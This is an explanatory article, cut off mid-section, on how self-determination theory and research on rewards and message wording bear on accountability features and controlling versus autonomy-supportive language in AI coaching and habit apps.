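# Controlling and autonomy-supportive language in AI coaching and accountability tools

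## What AI coaches do and how motivation theory describes them

An AI coach is a conversational program, now usually running on a language model, that helps a person set and pursue goals over repeated sessions. People use AI coaches for exercise, study, writing, sleep and sobriety. Habit apps serve many of the same purposes with less conversation. Both rely on accountability features, which make users answerable for their progress through check-ins, streaks, grades or reports to someone else. Designers add these features because they expect people to do more when they have to answer for what they did. Psychologists who study motivation have long worried that such pressure may get someone to act now but leave them caring less about the activity afterwards.

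### The features a user meets

Suppose a user who plans five runs a week but manages three signs up for the Google Health Coach, which Google released worldwide in May 2026 as part of a $9.99-a-month subscription. She starts with a conversation about her goals, daily routine, equipment and any injuries, and the program turns her answers into weekly targets and suggested workouts. According to Google's help page, she then receives a morning message about how well she slept and how ready her body is, a breakdown of her performance after each workout, and an evening recap that includes progress towards the plan. If she is travelling or wants an easier session, she can type that in and the plan changes. She can also leave the plan altogether. The coach can suggest changes too, such as an adjustment to the week after a poor night's sleep, an example given in Google's *A new, personal health coach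 is coming to Fitbit*.

Folk, a coach that works by text message and costs $20 a month, focuses on accountability. Folk's *an ai accountability partner that keeps you on track* invites users to set both the goal and the terms, for example four gym visits a week with a question every night. It distinguishes a reminder, which goes off once and needs no answer, from a check-in, which needs an answer and may include a request for proof. Folk also keeps a streak, a displayed count of the consecutive days or weeks in which the user did what she planned. She can set the tone anywhere from gentle to relentless and change it at any time. In a sample exchange, a user who promised 500 words a day admits at eight in the evening to having written none. Folk proposes 150 words in the next twenty minutes, "just enough to keep the streak alive", and announces another check at 8:25. Tomo's *Your Personal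 AI* describes a similar product that plans, checks in and keeps the streak going.

Many apps add a progress score. According to WPLG's *Nutrition apps can help build healthy habits* (2026), food trackers usually use green and red, show trophies or confetti for a good day, and nudge anyone who falls behind.

Some tools also involve a third party. The commitment app stickK lets users appoint someone who has the final word on whether they met their goal ("We'll take their word over yours"). Users can also pledge money that goes to a friend, a charity or an organisation they detest if they fail. Overlord goes furthest and can track a user's location and computer, block apps, charge her money and text her friends, all under rules she writes herself. One sample rule sends a co-founder the user's total productive time every night at eleven.

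"Accountability" can mean anything from a question in a chat window to a fine. *Conceptualising an Initial Design Space for Guidance in Digital Physical Activity Support* (2026), a design paper from researchers in Salzburg, offers a useful way to sort the products. One of its nine dimensions is who controls the guidance, which can be the system, the user, or both through negotiation. This dimension also covers whether the user can see why a suggestion appeared and whether she can override it. Another dimension is how the guidance feels to her, including its tone (encouraging, neutral or corrective) and its presence (whether the support persists, fades or deliberately goes quiet). The paper provides a vocabulary but leaves open which settings are best, and predicting that requires a theory of motivation.

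### Three needs and a range of reasons

According to self-determination theory (SDT), developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, motivation lasts when people can satisfy three psychological needs. Competence is the sense of being able to do something and getting better at it. Relatedness is the sense of being close to other people and mattering to them. Autonomy is the experience of acting willingly and for reasons one endorses. Ryan and Deci (2022), in *Self-Determination Theory*, hold that these needs are universal and that thwarting any one of them is harmful. The needs are conditions for motivation and are seldom goals themselves. For example, Ryan and Deci (2019) note in *Brick by Brick* that hardly anyone has autonomy as a goal; people have goals like running a half-marathon, and how fully they commit to them depends on how well the setting meets their needs.

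An AI coach could support the runner's need for competence, for instance by showing her that her pace has improved since March. It could also support or damage her autonomy. It is less clear whether it could meet her need for relatedness, because Ryan and Deci developed that idea around relationships between people, and friendly messages from a program may not have the same effect.

Unlike most earlier accounts, SDT distinguishes between kinds of motivation as well as amounts. Our runner might go out on a wet Tuesday for any of the following reasons.

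| Her reason for running | Name in the theory | Type |
|---|---|---|
| She loses $5 if she skips | External regulation | Controlled |
| She would feel guilty, or think less of herself | Introjected regulation | Controlled |
| She thinks running is good for her health, and her health matters to her | Identified regulation | Autonomous |
| Running fits with everything else she values | Integrated regulation | Autonomous |
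| She enjoys it | Intrinsic motivation | Autonomous |

The reasons are usually mixed. She may enjoy the run once she is out but still need the threat of the $5 penalty to go out at all.

Deci and Ryan count guilt as "controlled" motivation even though nobody else is pushing, because the person is pushing herself in much the way an outsider would. *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior* (Deci and Ryan, 1987) contrasts thoughts that begin "I have to" or "I should" with thoughts that begin "I'd find it valuable to". This matters for accountability features because a streak or a red square can work entirely through guilt. When a runner's count goes back to zero, she may scold herself even though no one else does.

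Internalisation is the process by which a person takes over a rule or value that first came from outside and makes it her own. If it stops halfway, the result is guilt: she has absorbed the rule without accepting it. If it goes further, she runs because she sees the point. Deci and Ryan describe the process as a movement away from dependence on outside prompts, and that gives a fairly demanding standard for an AI coach. On this view the coach has succeeded when the runner keeps going with her phone in a drawer. (A company that charges by the month has some reason to hope for a different outcome.)

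A person who has internalised the reasons for a chore can do it autonomously without enjoying it. Deci and Ryan give the example of someone who loves a clean house but dislikes cleaning. He acts autonomously if he cleans willingly because he values a clean house, but his behaviour is controlled if he cleans to win the approval of a visiting business associate.

### Autonomy without independence, structure without control

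Ryan and Deci distinguish autonomy from independence, though people often confuse the two. A person can depend on someone willingly, so relying on a coach does not in itself threaten autonomy. For example, a runner who hands her whole schedule to a coach because she is glad not to think about it is dependent but autonomous. If she instead used no app and forced herself out every morning from self-disgust, she would be independent, but her motivation would be controlled.

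The distinction makes products like Overlord harder to judge than they look. The user wrote the rule about the $5 herself, but that may not make it a choice in Deci and Ryan's stricter sense, which requires that she endorse the action as her own. If she sets up the fine on Sunday, she might still regard it on Thursday as her own tool, like putting the biscuits on a high shelf, or she might feel pressured by it. Her consent on Sunday is a reason to expect the first outcome, but doesn't guarantee it.

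Structure and control are just as easy to confuse. Structure, the opposite of vagueness, is whatever lets a person know what to aim for, how to get there and how far along she is. Control, the opposite of support for autonomy, is pressure to produce a particular result. A coach can therefore provide plenty of structure with very little control, or the reverse. Telling the runner to run whenever she feels like it puts no pressure on her but also gives her no help. A plan with five runs on named days, a reason for each and an easy way to move them is highly structured but need not feel like pressure.

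A limit can also be a form of structure. Deci and Ryan argue that a limit feels less controlling when the person who sets it avoids pressuring words and acknowledges that the other person might want something else. An AI coach that followed this approach would recommend rest to a runner with a sore shin, explain why, and acknowledge that it is annoying to miss a run on a sunny Saturday. "You must not run today" sets the same limit without the explanation or the acknowledgment. A related idea from teaching is scaffolding, temporary support that lets learners do what they could not yet do alone. The Salzburg paper applies it to exercise apps.

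### Information and control in the same message

Cognitive evaluation theory is the part of SDT about how outside events affect intrinsic motivation. Deci and Ryan developed it to explain early experiments on rewards. Its central claim is that an event has both an informational side, from which people learn how they are doing, and a controlling side, which pushes them towards an outcome. The event's effect depends on which side is more prominent to the person.

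How a reward, deadline, comment or check-in affects motivation depends on the meaning a person gives it, which Deci and Ryan call its functional significance. If a runner takes it as pressure, she comes to see the cause of her running as outside herself, her sense of autonomy drops, and her intrinsic motivation drops with it. If she takes it as news about her progress and still feels that the running is her own doing, her sense of competence rises and her motivation holds or grows. Deci and Ryan reserve the word "informational" for events that both affirm competence and leave people feeling self-determined, so an accurate number is not necessarily informational.

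On Sunday evening, an AI coach might send the runner this check-in: "You planned five runs this week and did three. What got in the way of the other two?"

She might read the question as information. She ran three times, one more than last week, and missed two runs on days with late meetings. Perhaps she could move those runs to the morning, or perhaps she could aim for four runs a week until the summer. The question helps her think, and she answers it for her own benefit.

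She might instead read the same message as control. Five runs was the standard, and she fell short of it. She feels she owes an explanation, and she notices that she is drafting one that sounds better than the truth. Next week she will do the fourth run so that she has something to report.

The message might also discourage her for reasons that have little to do with pressure. If this is the sixth Sunday she has seen a three, she may conclude that she isn't capable of doing this. Deci and Ryan call such events amotivating, meaning that they signal incompetence and are likely to make a person give up.

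Whether a user reads a message as controlling depends partly on the tool's design and partly on the user. Ryan and Deci say that threats, surveillance, grades and pressuring language tend to come across as controlling, and so does praise if it carries an expectation. In SDT's account of causality orientations, some people habitually look for what interests them in a situation and others for what it demands of them, though everyone does both to some degree. A user strongly inclined to look for demands could find one in almost any check-in.

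Some messages give users little useful information without being especially controlling. *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, November 2026) told readers how to turn Google's coach off. TechRadar's *The latest Google Health update lets you hide the AI Coach* reported that plenty of users had wanted to hide it. The complaint in the headline, that the coach "inanely comments on things you've already done", is about hearing nothing new. A coach can lose people by being dull as well as by being controlling, and cognitive evaluation theory covers dullness less fully.

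Because the theory depends so heavily on how people interpret an event, it can be made to fit any result. If a streak improves motivation, one can say that people took it as information, and if it damages motivation, that they took it as control. Deci and Ryan partly answer this by saying that one can predict from the definitions how most people will take an event before seeing its effects. The fair tests are therefore those in which researchers made that prediction beforehand or measured how controlled people felt along the way.

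### Reactance and loss of interest

Reactance is the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened, often by resisting what was asked. The psychologist Jack Brehm introduced the idea in 1966, independently of SDT. A person feels reactance only if she believes she is free to do something and then sees that freedom threatened, and the urge is stronger when the freedom matters more to her. She may do the opposite of what a message demands or think worse of whoever sent it. The forbidden option may also become more attractive to her.

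Reactance is different from a loss of interest, although the same controlling message can cause both. Reactance is a motivation, often an energetic one, to resist a demand. Suppose a text tells the runner that she must go out tonight, and she stays on the sofa out of irritation. On Saturday, when the app sends nothing, she runs ten kilometres and enjoys it, so her interest in running is intact. Now suppose instead that she obeys every text for four months without irritation, then cancels the subscription and never runs again. She showed no reactance, but she lost her own reason to run, and nobody could have seen this from the number of runs while the texts kept coming.

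Deci and Ryan write that control leads to "compliance or defiance". A product team will notice defiance quickly, because users ignore messages, reply rudely or uninstall the app. Compliance is harder to detect, since a user who runs only because of pressure from the coach can look as successful in the company's metrics as one who wants to run. To tell them apart, the team has to look at what each user does after the coaching stops.

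### How much, and for whom

The theory predicts the direction of an effect but mostly not its size, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to remove a streak. Researchers usually report an effect size, written *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. Suppose users of one coach average 3.4 runs a week and users of another average 3.0, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. Then *d* = (3.4 − 3.0) / 2 = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. (A variant, *g*, shrinks the figure slightly to correct for small samples.) If the numbers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that about 58 per cent of the first group run more than the average member of the second, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. A difference this small might matter a great deal to a company with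 a million users, even though no single runner would notice it.

An average effect can also hide opposite effects in some people. SDT gives reasons to expect these in people who read a check-in as a demand, who enjoyed running before anyone counted it, or who never agreed to the target. The features could still do more good than harm, since the pressure might be mild and the help substantial, or the user might have had no prior interest in running for the features to undermine. Do accountability features undermine the goals they serve, and if so, which features, for whom and when?

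## Deciding whether a goal has intrinsic motivation to lose

An accountability feature can undermine intrinsic motivation only if the user has some to begin with. Someone who loves drawing may draw less after a month of being paid or graded for it, but hardly anyone enjoys doing tax returns in the first place. So before choosing between a streak and a weekly question, a designer needs to know whether the user enjoys the activity. The best-known experiments on rewards used puzzles and drawing because people liked them, whereas people often go to a coach for help with things they would rather not do.

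### Deci's puzzle experiments

In 1971, most psychologists who studied rewards expected people to do more of an activity while a reward lasted and then return to their old level. Deci suspected that people might end up doing less than before. Those who had been solving puzzles out of interest could come to think of themselves as working for the money, and would then have less reason to continue when the money stopped.

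To test this, he had to measure interest without asking about it. *Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how he did so with 24 students and SOMA, a puzzle in which the player builds pictured shapes from blocks.

1. Each student came to the laboratory on three separate days. In the first session everyone worked on the puzzles without pay.
2. Halfway through, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. The student could carry on with the puzzles, read a magazine or do anything else, while an observer secretly timed how long he or she spent on the puzzles.
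3. In the second session Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. The other group worked as before and knew nothing about the money.
4. In the third session he told the paid group that the budget had run out. Everyone worked without pay again, and the observer timed another eight-minute break.

The timed break is the free-choice measure. The student has other things to do, earns nothing by continuing and believes that nobody is watching, so time spent on the puzzles is a fair sign of interest. The students Deci had paid spent less time on the puzzles in the third break than in the first, and the unpaid students showed no comparable drop.

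He then tested the idea at a college newspaper, where one team of four headline writers received 50 cents a headline for three weeks and another team of four received nothing. After the payments ended, the team that had never been paid kept getting faster, while the other barely improved. In a third experiment he replaced the money with encouraging comments, and the students who heard them kept up their interest while the comparison group's declined. A year later he found that students paid just for turning up did not lose interest in the puzzles either.

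These results were weak. The main effect in the first experiment was only marginally significant, and Ryan and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the theory, think a leading journal would probably reject the paper today. A later direct replication, again with 24 undergraduates, did not support Deci's conclusion. Puzzle time fell in both groups and varied greatly from person to person. With samples this small, neither result is strong evidence, and the case for undermining depends on the experiments that followed.

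### What the later experiments found

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments on tasks that people did not find dull. Of these, 101 used a free-choice measure and 84 used people's own reports of how interesting they found the task. *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023) did the same with 142 randomised laboratory experiments. A negative *d* in the table means that people who received the reward showed less interest afterwards than people who did not.

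| What people received | Free choice, Deci and colleagues | Free choice, Lehtivuori | Self-reported interest, Deci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward for doing the task at all | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.15 |
| A reward for finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | −0.17 |
| A reward for doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| A reward they had not expected | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.05 (not significant) |
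| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.31 |

If the times follow a bell curve, −0.40 means that about 66 per cent of the people who received no reward would spend longer on the task than the average person who received one. Many people who received a reward would still happily carry on.

Even that figure is probably too high for most users of an AI coach, because it comes largely from studies of children. Among college students, a reward for simply doing the task had an effect of −0.21, about half the size. Positive feedback clearly benefited students (+0.43) but had no reliable benefit for children. However, praise that includes a "should" can do harm.

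The effects on people's behaviour were much larger than the effects on their self-reports, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.35. Deci and colleagues trust the behaviour more, arguing that people may confuse enjoying the reward with enjoying the task. A sceptic could reply that someone who stops when the pay stops but still calls the puzzle interesting may just be taking a break. Either way, a team that only surveys its users about enjoyment could miss a drop in how much they do unprompted.

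The effect may also be temporary. In *The role of rewards in motivation*, Bardach and Murayama (2025) mention a rival explanation, that an activity seems flat for a while because the reward has just gone. If that fully explained the effect, it should fade. It did not fade in children, for whom the effect was −0.53 in studies that waited more than a week before testing. But nearly all the studies with a delay involved children, so they don't show whether adults recover.

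Two smaller sets of studies come closer to what accountability features do. In one, people could earn a larger reward by performing better, and some or all of them got less than the maximum, much like a runner who collects three of five possible weekly badges. The effect on free choice was −0.88, the largest negative effect in the review. But the comparison group received no feedback, so this figure combines the effect of the reward with the effect of negative feedback. In the few studies that gave both groups the same negative feedback, adding a reward made no measurable difference. The other set has only three studies, in which experimenters told people beforehand that their performance would be evaluated. These people did less in the free period even though the evaluation was positive, with an effect of −0.40. This evidence is thin, but it is a reason to be careful about announcing a weekly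 review of something the user already enjoys.

### The argument over dull tasks

A 1994 meta-analysis by the psychologists Judy Cameron and David Pierce concluded that teachers had no reason to avoid incentive systems and that researchers should abandon cognitive evaluation theory. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) objected, among other things, that the meta-analysis had averaged results from boring and interesting tasks. If a reward lowers interest in a good puzzle but doesn't affect interest in a tedious one, the average will make the reward look fairly harmless.

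The 1999 review had already tested this with experiments that included both kinds of task. In the 11 that used a free-choice measure, rewards had an effect of −0.68 on interesting tasks and +0.18 on dull ones. The effect on dull tasks narrowly missed statistical significance. This comparison is the best experimental evidence for sorting goals before choosing features.

But pooling dull and interesting tasks explains little of the disagreement between the two sides. When Deci and colleagues put the dull tasks back into their own analysis, the effect of all rewards on free choice moved only from −0.24 to −0.21. Most of the disagreement must have come from other choices, such as which comparison groups to use and which extreme results to drop.

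Cameron, Katherine Banko and Pierce concluded from a further meta-analysis in 2001 that rewards raise motivation on dull tasks. They also found, as Bardach and Murayama report, that rewards linked to how well people performed either increased intrinsic motivation or did not affect it.

By this stage the two sides agreed on more than their titles suggested. Both found that positive feedback tends to help, that unexpected rewards do no harm, and that people who expect a reward merely for taking part spend less time on the task afterwards. Neither expected a reward to undermine interest in a task that had been boring from the start. They still disagreed about whether rewards make people like dull tasks more, and about what happens when a reward depends on doing an interesting task well. Lehtivuori's newer figures partly support both sides on the second point, since rewards for good performance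 reduced free choice (−0.24) but slightly increased self-reported interest (+0.11).

The disagreement about dull tasks probably matters little to anyone building a coach. Whether the effect is zero or mildly positive, a small reward for finishing an expense report is unlikely to reduce the user's intrinsic motivation to do it.

### Getting people to act now

Getting the task done matters as well as what people freely choose to do after a reward ends. Someone who needs to file a tax return by Friday mainly wants to meet the deadline. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, reviewed four decades of research and found that incentives and intrinsic motivation can both contribute to performance. This is compatible with the puzzle experiments, which measured interest after the reward had ended, and Deci never denied that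 money could get people to act.

However, the gain may be modest. In a meta-analysis of economics experiments, Irsova and her co-authors corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found that financial incentives had only a weak effect on performance, even in the laboratory.

A reward might also help somebody start. Bardach and Murayama suggest that a person with no interest in a subject may begin studying it for the reward and then find the learning rewarding. As she learns more, she has more questions, sees more point in the subject and feels more capable, which makes further study more attractive. They warn that the outside reward could get in the way once this process has begun. On this view, a beginner at the guitar might benefit from a prize for practising in the first month but be better off without one in the sixth. Their review cites work in which snacks and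 coloured pens helped high-school students persist with an assignment, and other work in which temporary rewards increased engagement on balance. But the shift from studying for a reward to studying out of interest is still mostly a hypothesis, and they call for research on it.

### Who loses interest

An average of −0.40 could mean nearly everyone loses a little interest or some people lose a lot. In *Causality orientations moderate the undermining effect of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2010) looked for the second pattern. They used a questionnaire to pick 40 students who tended to see their actions as their own choice (autonomy-oriented) and 40 who tended to act on outside demands (control-oriented). All 80 solved four SOMA puzzles, and a randomly chosen half of each group received £1 per solution. The experimenter then left for six minutes to answer a text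 message, while a hidden camera recorded what the students did.

| Students' orientation | Time on puzzles, no reward | Time on puzzles, after £1 per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 178 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Autonomy | 282 seconds | 364 seconds |

The reward cut the control-oriented students' time on the puzzles by more than half. Autonomy-oriented students who received the money spent longer on the puzzles than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. Times within each group had a standard deviation of about 136 seconds, so an effect of −0.40 in the meta-analyses would correspond to a reduction of a little under one minute out of six.

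Hagger and Chatzisarantis think that the autonomy-oriented students took the money as a sign of skill and the others took it as pressure. Students who received the reward did report feeling more controlled (5.3 against 4.6 on a seven-point scale). But the researchers reported that comparison only for the two orientations together, and they did not test whether different interpretations of the reward explained the different times. With only 20 people in each group, the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

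Still, the pattern may be a problem for accountability products. Control-oriented people tend to rely on deadlines and rewards to get started, so they may be especially likely to sign up for an app that supplies them. If so, the app's most eager users could also be the ones who stand to lose the most intrinsic motivation, at least for activities they enjoy. A user's request for a strict coach is good evidence of what will get her to act this week, but weaker evidence of what will keep her interested.

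### From the laboratory to the app

An eight-minute break in an experiment is very different from a year of using a habit app. Most of the experiments gave people a reward in a single session. Deci and colleagues searched for studies with repeated reward sessions and a proper comparison group, and found two, with nine rewarded participants in total. Both showed small declines that could easily have been chance. An app might deliver hundreds of check-ins, and we can't tell from these experiments whether its users would get used to them or grow steadily more tired of them.

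Another difference is that researchers recruited students and children who would happily do a puzzle without a reward, whereas people tend to look for a coach because they are not doing what they mean to do. Undermining is harder to find in research closer to that situation. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper about reinforcement in autism therapy, cites a review of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities in which the average effect did not differ from zero. Lehtivuori's analysis of 42 workplace samples found almost no overall relationship between performance-based pay and intrinsic motivation (a correlation of 0.05), and a weak negative one (−0.10) where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative. Those workplace studies were observational, so they can't show whether the pay affected motivation.

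The biggest difference is in the activities. A man doing knee exercises after an operation, for example, values them because he wants to walk properly, but he has always found them tedious. An app that rewards each session has little enjoyment to undermine. The danger is that he never takes on the reason for the exercises as his own. He might then stop when the physiotherapist discharges him and the app no longer tracks his sessions, although his knee needs another four months of exercise.

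Deci and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that cognitive evaluation theory applies to interesting tasks and that with boring ones the issue is internalisation. So the figures of −0.40 and −0.36, which measure loss of intrinsic motivation, should not be used to forecast how a streak will affect someone who never had any for his physiotherapy. The theory also predicts that pressure will interfere with internalisation, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

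Failed internalisation matters more the longer an activity has to continue. A tax return is due once a year, so a reminder with a small penalty may be enough. Revision for one exam is similar, unless the student has to keep studying the subject. Rehabilitation, medication and exercise last for months or years, usually longer than the user will keep using an app.

### A short procedure for sorting goals

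A designer, or the coach in its first few conversations, can sort goals with two questions. The questions should be about the activity, not the outcome, because "pass chemistry" might involve both experiments the student loves and flashcards she hates.

1. Let the user try the activity a few times first. In the experiments in *People underestimate their capability to motivate themselves without performance-based extrinsic incentives*, participants found a task more engaging without such incentives than they had predicted, so a guess made at sign-up may be too gloomy.
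2. Ask: "Would you do this if nobody asked and nothing counted it?" If she would, treat the activity as enjoyed. A coach can check the answer by going quiet for a week, with her agreement, and seeing what she does.
3. If she wouldn't, ask: "Would you still want the result if nobody required it?" If so, the activity is valued but dull. If not, it is imposed.

| Kind of goal | Example | Predicted risk | Sensible starting point |
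|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed | Sketching in the evening | She comes to sketch for the reward or the grade, and sketches less when it ends | Leave out expected rewards and announced evaluations; offer specific feedback if she wants it |
| Valued but dull | Knee exercises after surgery | He does them only while the app prompts him | Use prompts and small rewards to get started, keep the reason in view, and plan how to withdraw the support |
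| Imposed | A step target set by an employer | She complies while someone is counting, resists, or fakes the numbers | Find out whether she accepts any part of the goal, and let her change or decline it before adding accountability |

The puzzle experiments support the first row fairly directly, but the other two rest mainly on the theory. A coach can't turn an imposed goal into a valued one by being friendly about it. If the employee doesn't care about walking 10,000 steps a day but would like her back to hurt less, she might choose a ten-minute walk after lunch as a goal, and the coach could start with that.

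The answers can change. A beginner who needed a prize to pick up the guitar may later play for fun, and a runner who loved her Saturday route may come to dread it while training for a marathon. Asking the two questions again every couple of months takes less than a minute, and the coach can then remove a feature that was useful at the start but no longer is.

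## Wording messages so that they support rather than pressure

A habit app can easily send someone several hundred messages a year. Rewording one takes a minute, so wording is among the easiest things a designer can change. Self-determination theory offers fairly detailed advice on wording. Experiments suggest that following this advice is harmless and sometimes helpful, but that it changes how people feel more than what they do.

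### A checklist for reading messages

The psychologist Johnmarshall Reeve (2009) treats the supportive and controlling styles as opposite ends of one continuum, so a message can be slightly controlling or very controlling. The checklist below draws on descriptions of these styles in two papers. In *Do athletes' responses to coach autonomy support and control depend on the situation …*, Delrue, Soenens and colleagues (2019) wrote lines for a supportive and a controlling judo coach. In *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, St. Germain, McKay and colleagues list five ingredients of supportive instructions, taken from a 2011 meta-analysis by Su and Reeve: non-controlling words, acknowledgement of negative feelings, an appeal to the person's own interests, a meaningful reason and a choice.

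| What to look for | Pressuring | Supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Command or offer | "Get out there tonight." | "Tonight is dry, if you'd like to move the run." |
| "Should" or plain fact | "You should be on four runs by now." | "You've done three of this week's five runs." |
| Guilt or acknowledgement | "Don't let yourself down again." | "Two late meetings didn't leave you much of an evening." |
| Threat or reason | "Skip this one and you can forget the race." | "The easy run gets your legs used to running often." |
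| Comparison with others or with her own past | "Most people on this plan managed all five." | "You're faster on this route than you were in March." |
| Conditional or specific praise | "Keep this up and I'll be proud of you." | "You held an even pace up both hills." |
| Loaded or open question | "Why did you skip it?" | "What would make Thursday's run easier?" |

The comparison row rests more on judgement than the others do. It is there because comparing her with other runners measures her week against someone else's.

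The supportive lines also have to be true. A coach that doesn't know why she missed the run shouldn't guess that her meetings ran late, and one that can't reschedule the run shouldn't offer to. Not every message needs all seven. A notification with five sentences of acknowledgement and rationale will annoy people who only wanted to know when it would rain.

### Hard cases

Suppose the coach writes, "Stop running until a physiotherapist has looked at that shin. If it's a stress fracture, another week could put you out for months." The message contains a command, but it is mostly structure because it gives the runner a reason she can check, and the reason concerns her own leg. The kind of reason matters, because the controlling coach in Delrue and colleagues' study also gave reasons, all of them about what the coach wanted. "Do the session, I've built the whole week around it" gives that kind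 of reason and is still pressure. Many commands, such as "Turn left at the bridge", don't feel bossy even without a reason.

False choice is harder to spot because it resembles supportive wording. If the runner has just said she doesn't want to run tonight, "Would you rather go at six or at seven?" lets her choose the time but not whether to run, which isn't a choice in Deci and Ryan's strict sense. A designer can test for this by answering "neither". The choice was real if the coach accepts the answer and changes the plan, but not if it asks again in ten minutes. "It's completely up to you, but serious runners don't skip Tuesdays" also offers a false choice, because the second half pressures her to run.

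Messages can also pressure people through friendly guilt, as in "I was all warmed up and waiting for you on Tuesday!" This works only if the runner feels bad about letting someone down, even though the tone is affectionate, the message doesn't contain the word "should", and nobody was waiting. Some streak notifications use the same trick. A warmer version that doesn't depend on guilt might be "Good to hear from you. Shall we look at the rest of the week?"

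Praise can also carry pressure. "Five out of five, just as you should" congratulates the runner but also implies that five was the least anyone expected. In *Control and information in the intrapersonal sphere* (1982), Richard Ryan gave college students feedback that either simply told them how well they had done or added a "should". Students who got the controlling version were less interested in the task afterwards. The 1999 meta-analysis of reward experiments included a few studies that made the same comparison, and people who received informational praise later chose to spend more time on the task than those who received controlling praise. So the benefit of positive feedback reported there depends partly on the wording. The evidence comes from a handful of laboratory studies, but phrases like "just as you should" are easy to leave out.

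### Rewriting a missed-run message

Suppose our runner's plan has her running on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday and Sunday. A late meeting makes her miss Tuesday's run, and on Wednesday morning the coach sends this:

> You missed Tuesday's run again. You should be past this by now. Don't let yourself down: get out there tonight.

A plain rewrite takes out the pressure and adds almost nothing:

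> Tuesday's run didn't happen. The next one is tomorrow, and there are three left this week.

The revised message omits "again", which turns one missed run into a fault of character. It also omits "should" and the appeal to guilt, and it replaces the command with a fact about the plan. The runner can still see where she stands. This version suits people who find sympathy from software irritating, and it still works when repeated, but it doesn't help her with Tuesdays.

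A fuller version puts support in place of the pressure:

> Tuesday's run didn't happen, which is no surprise with a meeting until eight. It was an easy run, mostly meant to get your legs used to running often. You could do it tonight, do twenty minutes instead, or leave it out this week. What suits you?

The opening acknowledges the obstacle, and it is honest only if she has told the coach about the meeting or shared her calendar. The reason given is what she would lose by skipping, which here isn't much. Skipping the run is one of the options, so the choice is real. The final question is about what to do next and doesn't ask her to explain herself.

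Some users like to hear things straight. For them the coach could write:

> That's three Tuesdays missed in a row. Tuesday isn't working. Do you want to move that run, drop to four a week, or give Tuesday one more try?

This message is blunter than the original but less controlling. It criticizes the schedule, which the runner can change, and points out a pattern she may not have noticed. The list includes trying Tuesday again because otherwise the coach would be offering only the two options it preferred.

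### One message in 89 countries

By far the largest test of such wording was about social distancing. In the first year of the pandemic, Oregon ran a campaign with the slogan "Don't accidentally kill someone", while New Zealand's government mostly explained why its advice worked. *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Legate et al., 2022) compared the two approaches in 25,718 people from 89 countries between April and September 2020. Each person was randomly assigned to read one of two short articles or no article. Both articles had the same facts and recommendations. The supportive one acknowledged how hard it is to change one's daily life, explained why distancing works and left people some choice about how to do it. The controlling one used shame, pressure and words like "should" and "must".

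| Average score | Controlling article | No article | Supportive article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling pressured | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.46 |
| Defiance | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Controlled motivation | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Autonomous motivation | 6.01 | 5.96 | 6.09 |
| Intention to keep distance next week | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

People who read the supportive article felt less defiant than those who read the controlling one, meaning they agreed less with statements such as that the advice made them want to do "exactly the opposite". The difference was 0.25 points on a seven-point scale, or a *d* of about 0.16. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 56 per cent of the supportive group would feel less defiant than the average reader of the controlling article.

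The theory did less well elsewhere in the table. Legate and colleagues had predicted that the controlling article would make people more defiant than no article at all, and in the full sample it didn't. The supportive article calmed people a little, and the shaming one left them where they were. (The people who read nothing had of course heard months of public messages already, many of them stern.)

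The controlling article increased controlled motivation. Its readers gave more weight to guilt and other people's disapproval than people who read nothing. But readers of the supportive article scored nearly as high, and the difference between the two articles was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance for a meaningful effect. They hadn't planned to compare the supportive article with no article, so that comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that even a kind reminder may make people think about what others expect. If so, a coach can't remove all the pressure from a check-in by phrasing it nicely.

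Neither article changed what people said they would do over the next week or the next six months. Legate and colleagues offer several explanations, including that most participants already kept their distance and meant to continue, which left little room for improvement. Participants had also seen hundreds or thousands of messages on the subject, so two more minutes of reading might not have much effect.

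One follow-up analysis partly supports the idea that people had already heard too much. Among the 1,981 participants who took part within a month of their country's restrictions, the gap in defiance between readers of the two articles was 0.74 points, about three times as large as in the full sample. In this group, the controlling article also made people more defiant than no article. Intentions didn't differ even in this group. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and these early participants may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is a reason to take more care over the first messages a new user receives than over later ones.

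### "Could", "must" and real options

The experiments closest to a habit app found even less. Smit, Zeidler and colleagues (2019) tested four versions of an online programme that encourages people to eat more vegetables (*Identifying the Most Autonomy-Supportive Message Frame in Digital Health Communication*). Some of the 525 Dutch adults read suggestions such as "you could try to bring snack vegetables to work", while others read "you must bring snack vegetables to work!" Separately, the researchers let some people choose which plans to make and gave the rest fixed advice.

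Using "must" instead of "could" did no detectable harm: people who read "must" rated the programme's support for their autonomy at about 3.8 out of 5, and people who read "could" rated it at about 3.7. People who could pick their own plans rated the programme slightly higher than those who could not, by about a quarter of a point out of ten (*d* of roughly 0.2). They also got more personal feedback, because the programme responded to each plan they chose, which may explain some of the difference.

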